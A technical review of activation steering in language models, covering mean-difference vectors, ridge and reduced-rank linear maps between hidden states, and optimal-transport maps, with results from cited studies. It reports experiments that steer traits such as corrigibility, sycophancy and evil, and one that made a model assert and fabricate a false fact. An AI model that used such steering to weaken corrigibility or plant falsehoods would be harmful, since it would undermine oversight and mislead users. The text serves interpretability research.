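# Learned linear maps between hidden states as steering interventions in language models

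## Hidden states, steering vectors and learned maps

Activation steering methods aim to change what a language model writes by intervening in its computation while it runs, without changing its weights (the numbers it learned in training). The simplest method adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state. A more flexible method passes the state through a learned linear map, so the change depends on that state. Researchers usually fit such maps on states stored from earlier runs, where they can measure how well a map predicts one set of states from another. That measurement takes little compute, but a map that predicts stored states well may not change the text, as steering is meant to do.

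### Hidden states during a run

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes one token at a time. It turns each token into a list of numbers, the token's embedding, and sends that list through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Both parts add their results to a running total. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update for one token at layer ℓ as

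h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + (attention output) + (feed-forward output).

The vector h_ℓ is the token's hidden state, or activation, after that layer. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by one more matrix to get a probability for every possible next token.

The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it. The stream holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Llama-2-7B, an open model common in steering research, has 4,096. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so an edit at layer 13 reaches every layer above. The edit also reaches later tokens, because attention copies information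 forward from earlier positions.

Programmers read or change a hidden state by attaching a hook, a small function that runs whenever a chosen layer finishes. The hook can save a copy of the state, called a cached activation, or return a different vector for the model to continue from. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), a hook adds a vector to the state at one chosen layer and token position. Experimenters must also choose how to represent a whole text with a single vector. Many methods use the last token's state, but Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, average over all tokens and found the average more robust.

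### The mean difference

Take a set of source states x, recorded on text without some behaviour, and a set of target states y, recorded on text with it. Call their means μ_s and μ_t. The mean difference is δ = μ_t − μ_s, and steering with it means replacing each state h by

h' = h + αδ,

where α sets the strength. A negative α pushes away from the behaviour.

The standard version is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) described in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They ran each multiple-choice question through the model twice, appending the answer letter that shows the behaviour the first time and the opposite letter the second. They subtracted the second run's hidden state at the letter from the first run's. The two prompts differ in a single token, so most of what they share cancels. Averaging the differences over hundreds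 of questions made the vector less noisy than in the earlier Activation Addition method, which used a single pair of prompts. During generation they added the vector at every token position after the user's prompt.

Pairing makes the data cleaner, but shuffling the pairs leaves the vector δ unchanged, because the average of the differences yᵢ − xᵢ equals the difference of the averages. A map fitted by regression does depend on the pairing, because regression predicts each yᵢ from its own xᵢ. It therefore needs paired states, where each x has its own y, rather than unpaired states, where there are only two collections.

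Panickssery and colleagues tried steering at every layer and found the strongest effects around layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter chat model. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean probability of the answer showing corrigibility (here, consenting to changes by its developers) was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with α = 1 and 0.45 with α = −1, over 50 held-out questions. The probability for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user seems to want, barely changed, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 with the vector added. Sycophancy steering did affect the smaller model's free text. Asked about eating only dessert at every meal, the model called this a great idea with α = 2 and warned about sugar and fat with α = −2. Larger multipliers degraded the writing, which limits how far α can be raised to compensate for a weak vector.

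A steering vector that works on average can still fail on many prompts. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 36 multiple-choice datasets on the chat version of Llama-2-7B. The vector moved the model away from the intended answer on about a third of the test prompts, with a range of 3% to 50% across datasets. The vectors worked best where the individual differences yᵢ − xᵢ pointed in roughly the same direction. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), concludes that a single fixed direction is too restrictive for some behaviours. This is a reason to try more flexible methods, but neither study shows that they work, because both steered only with constant vectors.

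### From a vector to a map

An affine map takes a state, multiplies it by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

T(x) = Ax + b.

Strictly, a linear map has no constant term, but the name is usually used for maps that have one too. For Llama-2-7B, the vector δ has 4,096 numbers, while a full matrix A has about 16.8 million. Many methods therefore restrict A. Rodríguez and colleagues use a diagonal A, which ignores all interactions between coordinates, so each coordinate has only its own multiplier and constant.

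Another restriction is on rank, the number of independent directions in which a matrix's outputs can vary. The change a map makes to a state is T(x) − x = (A − I)x + b, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. In a low-rank map, A − I has low rank, so the part of the change that depends on x lies in only a few directions. With rank one, A − I can be written as uvᵀ for two vectors u and v. The map then computes one number from the state, v·x, and adds (v·x)u + b to the state.

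To use a map for steering with adjustable strength, one moves the state part of the way from where it is to where the map would put it:

h' = h + α(T(h) − h).

At α = 0 the hidden state is unchanged, and at α = 1 the mapped state replaces it. Rodríguez and colleagues use this form and show that many earlier steering methods are linear maps with particular choices of the multiplier A and the constant b. In contrastive activation addition, A = I and b = δ, so T(h) − h = δ for every h and the formula becomes h + αδ.

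How a fitted map differs from the mean difference becomes clearer with a little algebra. Most fitting methods choose b so that the map sends the source mean exactly to the target mean, which gives b = μ_t − Aμ_s. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) writes its maps between two models in this centred form. Where source and target states share one space, substitution gives

T(x) − x = δ + (A − I)(x − μ_s).

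So the map adds δ, as before, plus a correction that depends on how the particular state differs from the source average. The corrections average to zero over the source states. Any improvement or extra damage from such a map, compared with adding the mean difference at the same strength, must come from the correction.

There are arguments for and against the correction. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) proved that if only the means must match, adding the constant vector δ is the affine change that moves the source states the least in squared distance. But a constant shift does not change the spread of the states. Rodríguez and colleagues found that individual activations in Gemma2-2B spread differently for toxic and non-toxic sentences, so a shift can move some states to values the model does not normally produce.

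### Scoring a map on stored states

The offline fit of a map is how well it predicts target states that played no part in fitting it. The usual score is R², the share of the targets' variance that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ‖yᵢ − T(xᵢ)‖² / Σ‖yᵢ − ȳ‖²,

where ȳ is the mean of the targets in the test set. A perfect map scores 1. Predicting ȳ every time scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0. The formula needs a known target for each source, so it applies to paired states and not directly to unpaired ones.

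Suppose each state has one coordinate. The sources are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and their targets are 1, 4, 4 and 7. The targets average 4, and their squared distances from 4 sum to 18. Suppose also that earlier data gave a mean difference of 2.5 and a map T(x) = 2x + 1.

| Prediction | Predicted targets | Sum of squared errors | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the mean difference | 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 | 5 | 0.72 |
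| Apply the map | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Always predict 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 18 | 0 |
| Apply a bad map, 7 − 2x | 7, 5, 3, 1 | 74 | −3.11 |

The map wins here because the targets are more spread out than the sources, which a constant shift cannot reproduce.

Held-out data matter because a large matrix can fit chance patterns in the training data. With fewer training pairs than coordinates, ordinary least squares can usually match every training target exactly and still predict new ones badly. Ridge regression guards against this by penalizing large coefficients, adding λ times the sum of their squares to the squared error. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fit a simpler map, from Llama-2-7B's hidden state at a person's name to that person's birth year. Ordinary least squares had a mean squared error of 0.05 on the training prompts and 0.38 on held-out ones, while ridge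 regression had 0.27 and 0.28. They scaled birth years to a variance of one, so the held-out errors correspond to an R² of roughly 0.62 for ordinary least squares and 0.72 for ridge.

### Reading, predicting and changing

Linear relations serve three purposes in this research, and evidence for one often gets taken as evidence for another.

*Reading* means recovering a concept from a hidden state. A linear probe does this with a fitted formula that turns the state into a label or a number, such as the birth year above. A probe that works shows that the state contains the information in a form a linear formula can extract, but not whether the model uses it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes decodability as a property of the reader, here the probe, and treats control over behaviour as a separate, causal question. The paper tried to answer that question by steering,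 but the experiment failed a check on the apparatus, and the paper draws no causal conclusion from it.

*Predicting* means computing one whole state from another. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) approximated how the model GPT-J turns a subject's state in the middle layers into the final state that produces the answer. For a relation such as "plays the instrument", one affine map should take the state for "Miles Davis" to a state that produces "trumpet", and do the same for other musicians and their instruments. For almost half of 47 relations, the map's top answer matched the model's own more than 60% of the time. Adding only a constant vector did worse, so the matrix improved these predictions. Linear maps can also predict one model's states from another's. For 20 pairs of models, *Thinking in Different Spaces*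 (2026) reports ridge maps with R² between about 0.62 and 0.68, using the best of 16 layer combinations for each pair.

*Changing* means editing a state so that the output changes. Hernandez and colleagues scored this separately from prediction. They inverted their map to find the edit that should make the state for Miles Davis yield Cat Stevens's instrument, inserted the edited state, and checked whether the model now answered "guitar". An intervention's causal effect is the change it produces in the output, and its side effects are changes to text unrelated to its purpose. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), adding a concept direction should ideally change the target concept in the output without changing concepts that could vary independently of it.

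Emneby and colleagues show that a linear probe can read a property accurately from a hidden state even when steering along the probe's direction barely changes the output. In a prompt about one person, they replaced the state's component along the probe's direction with the value from another person's prompt, then compared the decade of birth that Llama-2-7B predicted with the second person's real decade. With the direction from ordinary least squares, the mean squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge direction reduced it to 7.1, close to the 6.4 of a direction trained directly for its effect on the output. Poor generalisation might explain the least-squares failure in Llama, given the held-out error of 0.38, but it can't explain the result in their second test, which used a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process. There the least-squares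 probe's held-out error was about a tenth of the ridge probe's, and steering with it still did almost nothing.

The experiment is limited as evidence about maps in two ways. The researchers chose the ridge penalty by its effect on the output, so they partly selected for good steering. They also used a probe that returns only a birth year, whereas a map returns a whole hidden state. The result suggests that a map that predicts well may not steer well, but testing this directly requires using maps.

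A test of whether better prediction helps steering starts with a map T whose held-out R² is well above that of x + δ on the same pairs. If better prediction does help, replacing h with h + α(T(h) − h) should move the model's text further toward the target behaviour than h + αδ does, without more side effects. The outcome depends on how the later layers process the correction (A − I)(h − μ_s), which R² on stored states does not measure.

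## Maps fitted on paired hidden states

With paired states, the best matrix A for a regression has an exact formula, which an ordinary computer can solve without training a network. Researchers must still choose what the penalty shrinks A towards and how many directions the correction may use, and both choices matter a great deal for steering.

### Where the pairs come from

A pair can come from running the same text twice. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) first let a model answer a question with an extra instruction in the prompt, for example to flatter the user. They then run the finished answer through the model twice, once after the prompt with the instruction and once after the prompt without it. The answer's words are the same both times, so every token has one state with the instruction's influence (y) and one without it (x), and y − x is the instruction's effect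 on that token. A long answer gives hundreds of pairs, but neighbouring tokens resemble each other, so a fair test set should hold out whole questions.

Other researchers pair hidden states from two different texts. An informal post, *Iterative Matrix Steering*, pairs English sentences with French ones, and statements that the Moon is made of rock with statements that it is made of cheese. The tokens in two such sentences may not line up, so the experimenter must choose one state to represent each sentence. Any accidental difference in wording also contributes to y − x.

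A third method takes both states from one run of the model. *Activation Transport Operators* (Szablewski and Masiak, 2025) pairs a token's state at one layer with the same token's state some layers later. Any text can supply these pairs, so data are plentiful, but the map is fitted to predict the model's own processing, not to produce a new behaviour. Researchers also pair the states of two different models processing the same text, which lets them transfer steering vectors from one model to the other.

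### The ridge solution

Suppose there are n pairs of states with d coordinates each. The fit has three steps.

1. Subtract the means. Put the deviations xᵢ − μ_s into the rows of a matrix X, and the deviations yᵢ − μ_t into the rows of a matrix Y.
2. Choose A to minimise Σ‖(yᵢ − μ_t) − A(xᵢ − μ_s)‖² + λ‖A‖², where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. The solution is A = YᵀX(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹.
3. Set b = μ_t − Aμ_s.

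The matrix XᵀX describes how the source coordinates vary together, and YᵀX describes how the target coordinates vary with them. When there are fewer pairs than coordinates, XᵀX has no inverse, so the formula fails without the penalty. Adding λI makes the matrix invertible. The constant b is not penalised, so one can centre the states first and compute b afterwards.

The ridge penalty shrinks some directions more than others. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) shows this with the principal components of the source states, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. If the squared deviations along one component sum to s², ridge multiplies the least-squares prediction from that component by s²/(s² + λ). A component with s² = 9λ keeps 90% of its effect, and one with s² = λ/9 keeps 10%. Directions in which the source states hardly differ therefore contribute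 almost nothing, even if the model's later layers are sensitive to them, and this is one possible cause of weak steering. Researchers usually choose λ by the error on held-out pairs.

The same solution can also be written as A = Yᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹X, which requires inverting an n × n matrix instead of a d × d one. With 500 pairs from Llama-2-7B, the matrix has 500 rows instead of 4,096. This form also makes two limits of the map easy to see. A gives zero for any deviation perpendicular to all the training source deviations. A(x − μ_s) is always a weighted sum of the training deviations yᵢ − μ_t, so the map cannot produce a deviation outside their span.

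*StateBridge* (2026) proves the output limit in a setting where one language model sends hidden states to another as a message. The targets are token embeddings, so a ridge map can output only linear combinations of those targets, whatever the penalty. For this reason, the paper uses a Procrustes map instead of ridge. A Procrustes map can rotate or reflect the states but not stretch them.

### The mean difference inside the map

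Because b = μ_t − Aμ_s, the fitted map's push splits into δ and the correction:

T(x) − x = (μ_t − μ_s) + A(x − μ_s) − (x − μ_s) = δ + (A − I)(x − μ_s).

The correction averages to zero over the source states, so the average push is δ whatever A is.

Two consequences affect experiments. The cross term between the two parts also averages to zero, so the average squared length of the push is

‖δ‖² + average of ‖(A − I)(x − μ_s)‖².

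The first part is the minimum needed to match the means, as Singh and colleagues proved, and the second is what the map adds. If the map changes the text more than δ does at the same α, that may just be because it moves the hidden states farther. A fair comparison should therefore also match the size of the two interventions or the damage they do.

The other consequence is that the average push changes if the states a model produces while writing have mean m instead of μ_s. It becomes δ + (A − I)(m − μ_s), whereas steering with the mean difference does not add the second term. A map fitted on short factual statements and applied to a long conversation can thus push all the states in an unintended direction.

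The correction is useful only if it predicts how individual pairs differ from the average. When the differences yᵢ − xᵢ vary across pairs, as they tend to where Braun found fixed vectors unreliable, the remainder yᵢ − xᵢ − δ may depend linearly on x, depend nonlinearly on x, or come from wording unrelated to x. A linear map has an advantage on new pairs only in the first case.

A method designed to vary its correction with the input can also end up applying nearly the same correction every time. *Repairing Speech Access After Text Updates with Frozen Affine Fields* (2026) uses paired hidden states from spoken and written versions of the same input. It first learns a small set of coordinates by predicting the centred difference between the two states from the centred speech state. A later training stage uses these coordinates to correct the speech states and improve the model's answers. In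 one diagnostic test, the method could choose among 64 corrections according to the input, but it put almost all its weight on the same one each time.

### What the penalty shrinks towards

Ordinary ridge regression shrinks the entries of A towards zero. This is a sensible default for many prediction tasks, where a zero coefficient means that an input has no effect. In steering, however, A = 0 gives T(x) = μ_t for every x, so the map replaces every hidden state with the same vector and the model loses the information about the text that the original state held.

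Alternatively, a strong penalty on A − I pulls A towards the identity, so T(x) approaches x + δ, where δ is the mean difference. For example, if μ_s = (0, 0), μ_t = (2, 0) and x = (1, 3), shrinking A to zero sends x to (2, 0), while shrinking A − I to zero sends it to (3, 3) and keeps its second coordinate. With α = 0.5, the first map moves x to (1.5, 1.5) and the second moves it to (2, 3).

The difference matters even at moderate penalties. Suppose every target in the training data is exactly its source plus (2, 0), so the correct output for x is (3, 3). Suppose also that the two coordinates vary independently and that the penalty equals the sum of squares s² along each. Ordinary ridge then halves the correct A = I and gives T(x) = (2, 0) + (0.5, 1.5) = (2.5, 1.5). Penalizing A − I leaves A = I unchanged, because A − I is already zero, and the map gives (3, 3).

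Ridge regression towards a chosen value is a standard technique. *Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets* (2020) gives the solution for any target, and with the identity as the target it becomes, in the notation used here,

A = (YᵀX + λI)(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹.

Ordinary ridge regression of the centred differences yᵢ − xᵢ − δ on the centred sources gives A − I, so this formula needs no separate implementation.

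Hastie describes a trick that explains why the two penalties behave differently. Ordinary ridge gives the same answer as least squares with d fake pairs added to the centred data. Each fake source lies at distance √λ from the origin along a different coordinate axis, and its target is zero. In a steering map, these pairs pull the fit towards shrinking deviations from the mean to zero. Penalising A − I corresponds to fake pairs whose targets equal their sources, which pulls the fit towards leaving deviations unchanged.

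The choice of target matters most in directions that the training data do not cover. After centring, 140 pairs span at most 139 directions. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, an ordinary ridge map fitted on them replaces the state's component in at least 3,957 directions with that of μ_t. The map with the identity target only adds δ to the state in those directions. The difference may barely show on held-out pairs of the same kind, since they too vary little in those directions, but text on another subject may vary in them a lot.

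*StateBridge* does not centre the states, so a very strong penalty shrinks the message to zero, a limit the paper calls "silence". With centring, the limit is μ_t. This failure is less obvious because the model receives a plausible state, although it is the same one at every token.

### Limiting the rank

A full matrix has far more entries than most sets of pairs can determine. At d = 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 correction has 65,536 (two matrices of 8 × 4,096), not counting δ. Each pair provides 4,096 target numbers, so it takes 4,096 pairs to match the number of entries in the full matrix, but only 16 for the rank-8 correction.

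Reduced-rank regression finds the matrix of a given rank with the smallest squared error. Wu and Pillow (2025) explain the method for recordings from pairs of brain regions in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, but the algebra applies to any paired vectors. For steering, it is natural to limit the rank of A − I.

1. Regress the centred differences yᵢ − xᵢ − δ on the centred sources xᵢ − μ_s. Call the resulting d × d matrix B.
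2. Compute the predictions B(xᵢ − μ_s) for all training pairs, and find the r perpendicular directions along which these predictions vary most. Put them into the columns of a matrix V.
3. Keep only the part of each prediction that lies in those directions, which gives A − I = VVᵀB.

The map is then T(x) = x + δ + VVᵀB(x − μ_s). The last term vanishes at r = 0, leaving only the shift by the mean difference δ, and the map becomes the full regression at r = d.

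Skipping step 2 and truncating the matrix B directly can discard the inputs that explain the most variance in the output. Direct truncation keeps the r largest components of B's singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces in order of size. Wu and Pillow give an example in which one input has twice the weight of the other, but the other has nine times the variance. The first accounts for 2² × 1 = 4 units of variance in the output, and the second for 1² × 9 = 9. Truncating B keeps the first input, while reduced-rank regression keeps the second. The two methods agree when the inputs vary equally in all directions.

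A ridge penalty can be combined with a rank limit. *Higher Order Reduced Rank Regression* (2025) credits the combination to the statisticians Mukherjee and Zhu. Wu and Pillow replace the least-squares matrix with the ridge matrix and leave the other steps unchanged. Minimising the penalised error exactly also requires replacing XᵀX with XᵀX + λI in step 2, which includes the predictions for Hastie's fake pairs. The difference is slight when the penalty is small.

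An experimenter can hold the layer, the pairs and δ fixed and raise the rank r from 0, so that any change in the output comes from the input-dependent part. The penalty can affect which rank looks best. Wu and Pillow predicted the activity of 37 neurons in one visual area of a monkey's brain from 111 neurons in another. Prediction without a penalty was best at rank 4, while prediction with a ridge penalty kept improving up to rank 7 and was better at every rank. Without a penalty, an experimenter might conclude that higher ranks are useless when they are only noisy.

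A full matrix can sometimes be useful even when fitted on few pairs. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fitted one by ordinary least squares on 140 pairs, each consisting of a concept vector injected into a model and the change it produced further on. On new concepts, the predicted change had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the real one, where 1 means the same direction. A model that only rescaled the injected vector reached 0.44, and one that predicted the same change every time reached 0.31. These baselines do not include the rank-0 map, which would keep the injected vector and add a constant to it. The results therefore show that a matrix helps, but not how much of the gain this simpler map would have achieved. Cosine similarity also ignores errors in the length of the predicted change.

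### Weak and strong penalties in generated text

*Iterative Matrix Steering* describes how the penalty affects a model's writing, based on one author's informal experiments on Gemma3-1B, a small open model. The author fits a centred ridge map for each layer, from the bottom up, accounting for the changes made by earlier maps. The maps are also sparse, changing between 20 and 300 coordinates in most layers. Across the whole model, they changed 2,568 coordinates to switch the language and 6,636 to overwrite a fact.

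The fact concerned the Moon's composition. With a weak penalty, the model wrote that the Moon was made of rock, then corrected this to cheese. With a strong penalty (λ above 1,500), it answered fluently that the Moon was made of cheese and invented a history of scientific theories to support the claim. The author attributes this to a strong penalty filtering out noise and leaving the main part of the concept.

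There may be a simpler explanation. As λ grows, a ridge map approaches either the constant state μ_t or the addition of the mean difference δ, depending on what the penalty shrinks. In the first case, each steered layer moves its states towards the average state of a sentence about a cheese Moon. In the second, it adds the vector from rock to cheese. Either could make a model talk persistently about cheese without a learned relation between individual source and target states. A run with δ alone, at the same layers and coordinates, would test this explanation against the author's. The threshold of 1,500 means little for other models, because the effect of λ depends on its size relative to s², which grows with the number of pairs and the scale of the states.

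The evidence is also thin. The post relies on sample answers, and when a reader asked about perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text), the author replied only that it seemed low. The reader also wondered whether the model retained the fact that the inner planets are rocky. According to the author, the edit is precise only in contexts that the training prompts cover, and changing a whole concept would take a very large set of prompts. Correcting grammar mistakes in the prompts slightly weakened the steering, which suggests that the maps also capture incidental features of the wording.

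### Imitating what a prompt does to each token

Heyman and Vandeputte noted that prompting often steers better than adding vectors does, and studied what a prompt does to the hidden states. They measured y − x for each token of answers written under an instruction. The length of this difference varied greatly from token to token, whereas a fixed vector makes a change of the same length at every token. The difference was large at sentence boundaries and at places where the answer could turn towards or away from the trait, and small at many other tokens.

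There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that a fixed vector is enough. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) proves that, for a given state, adding the same vector to the hidden states of existing tokens can reproduce an added prompt's effect on the attention output. But the vector depends on that state. It reproduces the effect exactly only for other states within a certain subspace, which longer prompts can shrink.

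Heyman and Vandeputte's replacement keeps one direction z and lets its strength depend on the state:

h' = h + α · max(0, w·h + c) · z.

The vector w and the number c work like a probe that estimates how strongly the prompt would have acted at this token. Where w·h + c is positive, the formula is an affine map whose matrix differs from the identity by the rank-one matrix αzwᵀ. Elsewhere it leaves the state unchanged. It is more restricted than the rank-one map of the previous section in one respect, because its constant term must also point along z. No closed formula gives the best z, w and c because of the cut-off at zero, so the researchers train them by gradient descent. The main objective is to match the states of the prompted run at the steered layer and all later layers.

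One test used instructions that make a model evil, sycophantic or prone to invent facts. For each trait, the researchers combined 20 training questions with five instructions that elicit it and sampled ten answers per combination, giving 1,000 answers before filtering. They discarded answers that were incoherent or did not show the trait, so the method learned only from successful prompting. To compare methods, they adjusted the strength of each intervention until a judge model rated the coherence of its answers at 80 out of 100, then recorded the trait score. Matching coherence prevents a method from scoring higher just because a stronger intervention was used at the expense of text quality.

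| Steering at one layer | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Fixed vector, trained to match the prompted states | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| Token-specific strength, trained the same way | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |

The token-specific method beats the mean difference by a wide margin on the two Llama models, but most of that margin comes from training the vector, not from making its strength depend on the state. On Llama-3.2-3B, training adds 33 points and token-specific strength adds another 12. Qwen is the only model where the whole improvement comes from the token-specific part. When the researchers steered all layers instead of one, both the trained fixed vectors and the token-specific ones scored between 96 and 99. Scores this close to the top of the scale give little evidence about which is better.

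At the higher coherence that prompting achieves, the single-layer version scored lower than the prompt on all three models (66.8 against 91.5 on Llama-3.2-3B, for example). The version that steers all layers scored higher than the prompt on all three.

Results are also mixed on AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must work a given concept into its answers, scored from 0 to 2. With steering at one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the mean difference scored 0.322, the fixed vector trained to match prompted states 0.903, and the token-specific version 0.900. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the scores were 0.178, 0.311 and 0.367, in the same order.

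The method was more clearly limited on instructions about format. With one layer of Phi-3-mini steered to match the prompted states, answers followed the instruction 29% of the time, compared with 12% without steering and 73% with the prompt. Training the same rank-one formula to make the prompted answers more likely, instead of to match the hidden states, raised this to 63%. For several kinds of instruction, the error in matching the states hardly fell during training. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that a single direction cannot represent what those prompts do, and suggest trying higher ranks. Some instructions also contained numbers, such as how many sections to write, and a method with one setting per instruction type cannot express them.

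They also measured how closely each method's change to the hidden states matched the prompt's, on sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B. An error of 0 is a perfect match, and no intervention gives an error of 1. Single-layer methods had errors above 1 at the layer where they acted but below 1 in later layers, because the later layers transform the states they receive.

### Replacing a state with its prediction

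Szablewski and Masiak tested their maps differently, by replacing the real state with the predicted one. They used Gemma 2 2B, whose states have 2,304 coordinates, and collected states over 250,000 tokens of ordinary text. They fitted ridge maps from the state at one layer to the state k layers above it at the same token, using 60% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

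The researchers scored the predictions on selected features, which are directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states into sums of a few parts. For target layer 10, maps across one or four layers predicted many features with an R² above 0.95. The fit generally worsened over longer distances and in later layers, where the model seems to compute more new features. At layer 21, however, predictions were worst from ten layers below and improved again from further away, which the researchers do not explain.

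The causal test removed the upstream state, inserted the map's prediction at the target layer, and measured how well the model still predicted text. Setting the state at the target layer to zero served as the worst case. When five of 256 positions were replaced, maps spanning fewer than five layers caused less than 1.2% of the worst-case damage, and maps spanning ten layers caused 7.1%. So the predicted states preserve most of what the model needs to predict text, which a high R² alone could not establish.

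However, the zero vector is a very weak baseline because it is unlike any state the model normally produces, so almost any reasonable guess should do better. The rank-0 map x + δ, which copies the earlier state forward and corrects its mean, would be a much stronger baseline, because the residual stream carries most of a state forward unchanged across short distances. Szablewski and Masiak compare their maps only with the unedited model and the zero vector, so the contribution of the fitted matrix remains unknown.

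Szablewski and Masiak estimate that about 2,198 of the 2,304 dimensions take part in linear prediction from one layer to the next, and 1,291 across ten layers. These estimates describe the full map A, not the correction A − I, so they don't rule out a low-rank correction. A layer that copied its input exactly would need all 2,304 dimensions by this count, even though its correction would have rank 0. Finding how many directions a steering correction needs would require analysing A − I on pairs in which the target states show a new behaviour. Szablewski and Masiak did not try to change any particular feature of the text, and they name that as future work.

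## Maps fitted on two unpaired sets of hidden states

Many datasets have no pairs. For example, toxic and polite comments come from different people writing about different things, so no polite comment is the counterpart of a particular toxic one. Pairing their hidden states at random for a regression does not help, because random partners are uncorrelated on average. With enough data, the regression gives an A close to zero, which sends every state to roughly the target mean μ_t.

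Without pairs, one can still require the mapped source states to resemble the target states as a group, for instance by having the same mean, or the same mean and spread. Many maps meet such a requirement. If both sets of states form round clouds, one can move the first onto the second and then rotate it about its centre by any angle. The rotation changes the states without improving the match. Researchers therefore look for the map that meets the requirement while moving the states least, usually in average squared distance. This is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least movement.

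### The least change that matches the means

Singh and colleagues use an affine map that changes source states and leaves target states alone. They first require only that the mean of the mapped source states equal the mean of the target states. The translation x + δ, where δ is the target mean minus the source mean, is the affine map that meets this requirement while moving the states least. This result holds for distributions of any shape with finite means and covariances.

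The proof is short. Only the correction depends on A, and it increases the average squared length of the push by

tr[(A − I)Σ_s(A − I)ᵀ],

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and Σ_s is the covariance matrix of the source states, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. This amount cannot be negative, and A = I makes it zero.

If the source states vary in every direction, A = I is the only solution. They cannot do so when there are fewer states than coordinates. The general solution is then A = I + M(I − P), where M is any matrix and P projects onto the directions in which the source states vary. *Representation Surgery* writes the product M(I − P) in the reverse order in its proof, which does not generally satisfy the proof's own condition. All these maps give the same outputs on the training states but may give very different outputs on new text, so A =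 I is a cautious choice that the data do not require.

The reason for matching means comes from research on erasing concepts from hidden states. Belrose and colleagues proved that if two groups have the same mean, no linear classifier can distinguish them better than a classifier that ignores the state. Adding δ to the source states therefore removes the difference that a linear probe could detect. A nonlinear classifier might still distinguish the groups, for example by a difference in spread, and so might the later layers of a language model, which are also nonlinear.

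### Matching the spread as well

An affine map turns the source covariance Σ_s into AΣ_sAᵀ, so matching the spread means requiring AΣ_sAᵀ = Σ_t. If both covariance matrices have full rank, the affine map that does this with the least movement is

A = Σ_s^(−1/2) (Σ_s^(1/2) Σ_t Σ_s^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_s^(−1/2), b = μ_t − Aμ_s.

Here Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues whose square is Σ, and Σ^(−1/2) is its inverse. The formula follows in three steps.

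1. Every matrix Σ_t^(1/2) Q Σ_s^(−1/2), where Q is a rotation or reflection, satisfies the covariance requirement.
2. For all of these, the average squared length of the correction is tr(Σ_s) + tr(Σ_t) − 2tr(AΣ_s). Only the last term depends on the choice of Q, so the least movement comes from the largest tr(AΣ_s).
3. Let B = Σ_s^(1/2) A Σ_s^(1/2), which has the same trace as AΣ_s. The requirement fixes BBᵀ = Σ_s^(1/2) Σ_t Σ_s^(1/2). Among all matrices with this BBᵀ, the symmetric square root has the largest trace. Solving for A gives the formula.

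Singh and colleagues reach the same formula, but they are wrong to claim that the constraints alone determine the map and that the objective is irrelevant. As Step 1 shows, if both covariances equal I, every rotation about the mean satisfies the constraints, and only the least-movement objective selects A = I.

If Σ_s = Σ_t, the formula gives A = I and the map is a translation by δ. Any advantage over translation must therefore come from differences in spread or correlation between the two sets of states. If both sets are Gaussian, the formula gives the map between them with the smallest mean squared distance, even when nonlinear maps are allowed, as Knott and Smith showed in 1984. Otherwise, it matches the means and covariances but not necessarily the full distributions. The map also cannot move separate clusters of source states in unrelated directions, as cluster-specific steering is meant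 to do.

A covariance matrix for Llama-2-7B has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far more than a few hundred texts can determine. A common remedy is to add λI to both covariances. In directions where neither set of hidden states varies, both covariances then equal λI, so the map leaves deviations from the mean unchanged and only adds the difference in means, δ. As λ grows, the whole map approaches x + δ, as does a ridge map with its penalty on A − I.

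Singh and colleagues tested whether the spread of the states holds information that translation misses, using short biographies labelled with gender and profession. They moved the states of men's biographies towards those of women's biographies, then trained a classifier to predict the profession. With states from Llama-2-7B, the typical gap between the sexes in the rate of correct predictions was 0.143 without steering. Translation reduced it to 0.139, and matching the covariances too reduced it to 0.085. Accuracy stayed between 78% and 80%. In a second experiment, on the sentiment of tweets in two American dialects, translation reduced the gap as much as the full map did. Both experiments measure the predictions of new classifiers trained on the steered states, and the model generates no text.

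### One coordinate at a time

Linear-AcT, the method of Rodríguez and colleagues, avoids the large matrix by using diagonal maps. It relies on the fact that, in one dimension, preserving the order of the values moves one set onto another with the least total movement. The lowest source value goes to the lowest target value, the second lowest to the second lowest, and so on. Fitting one coordinate takes three steps.

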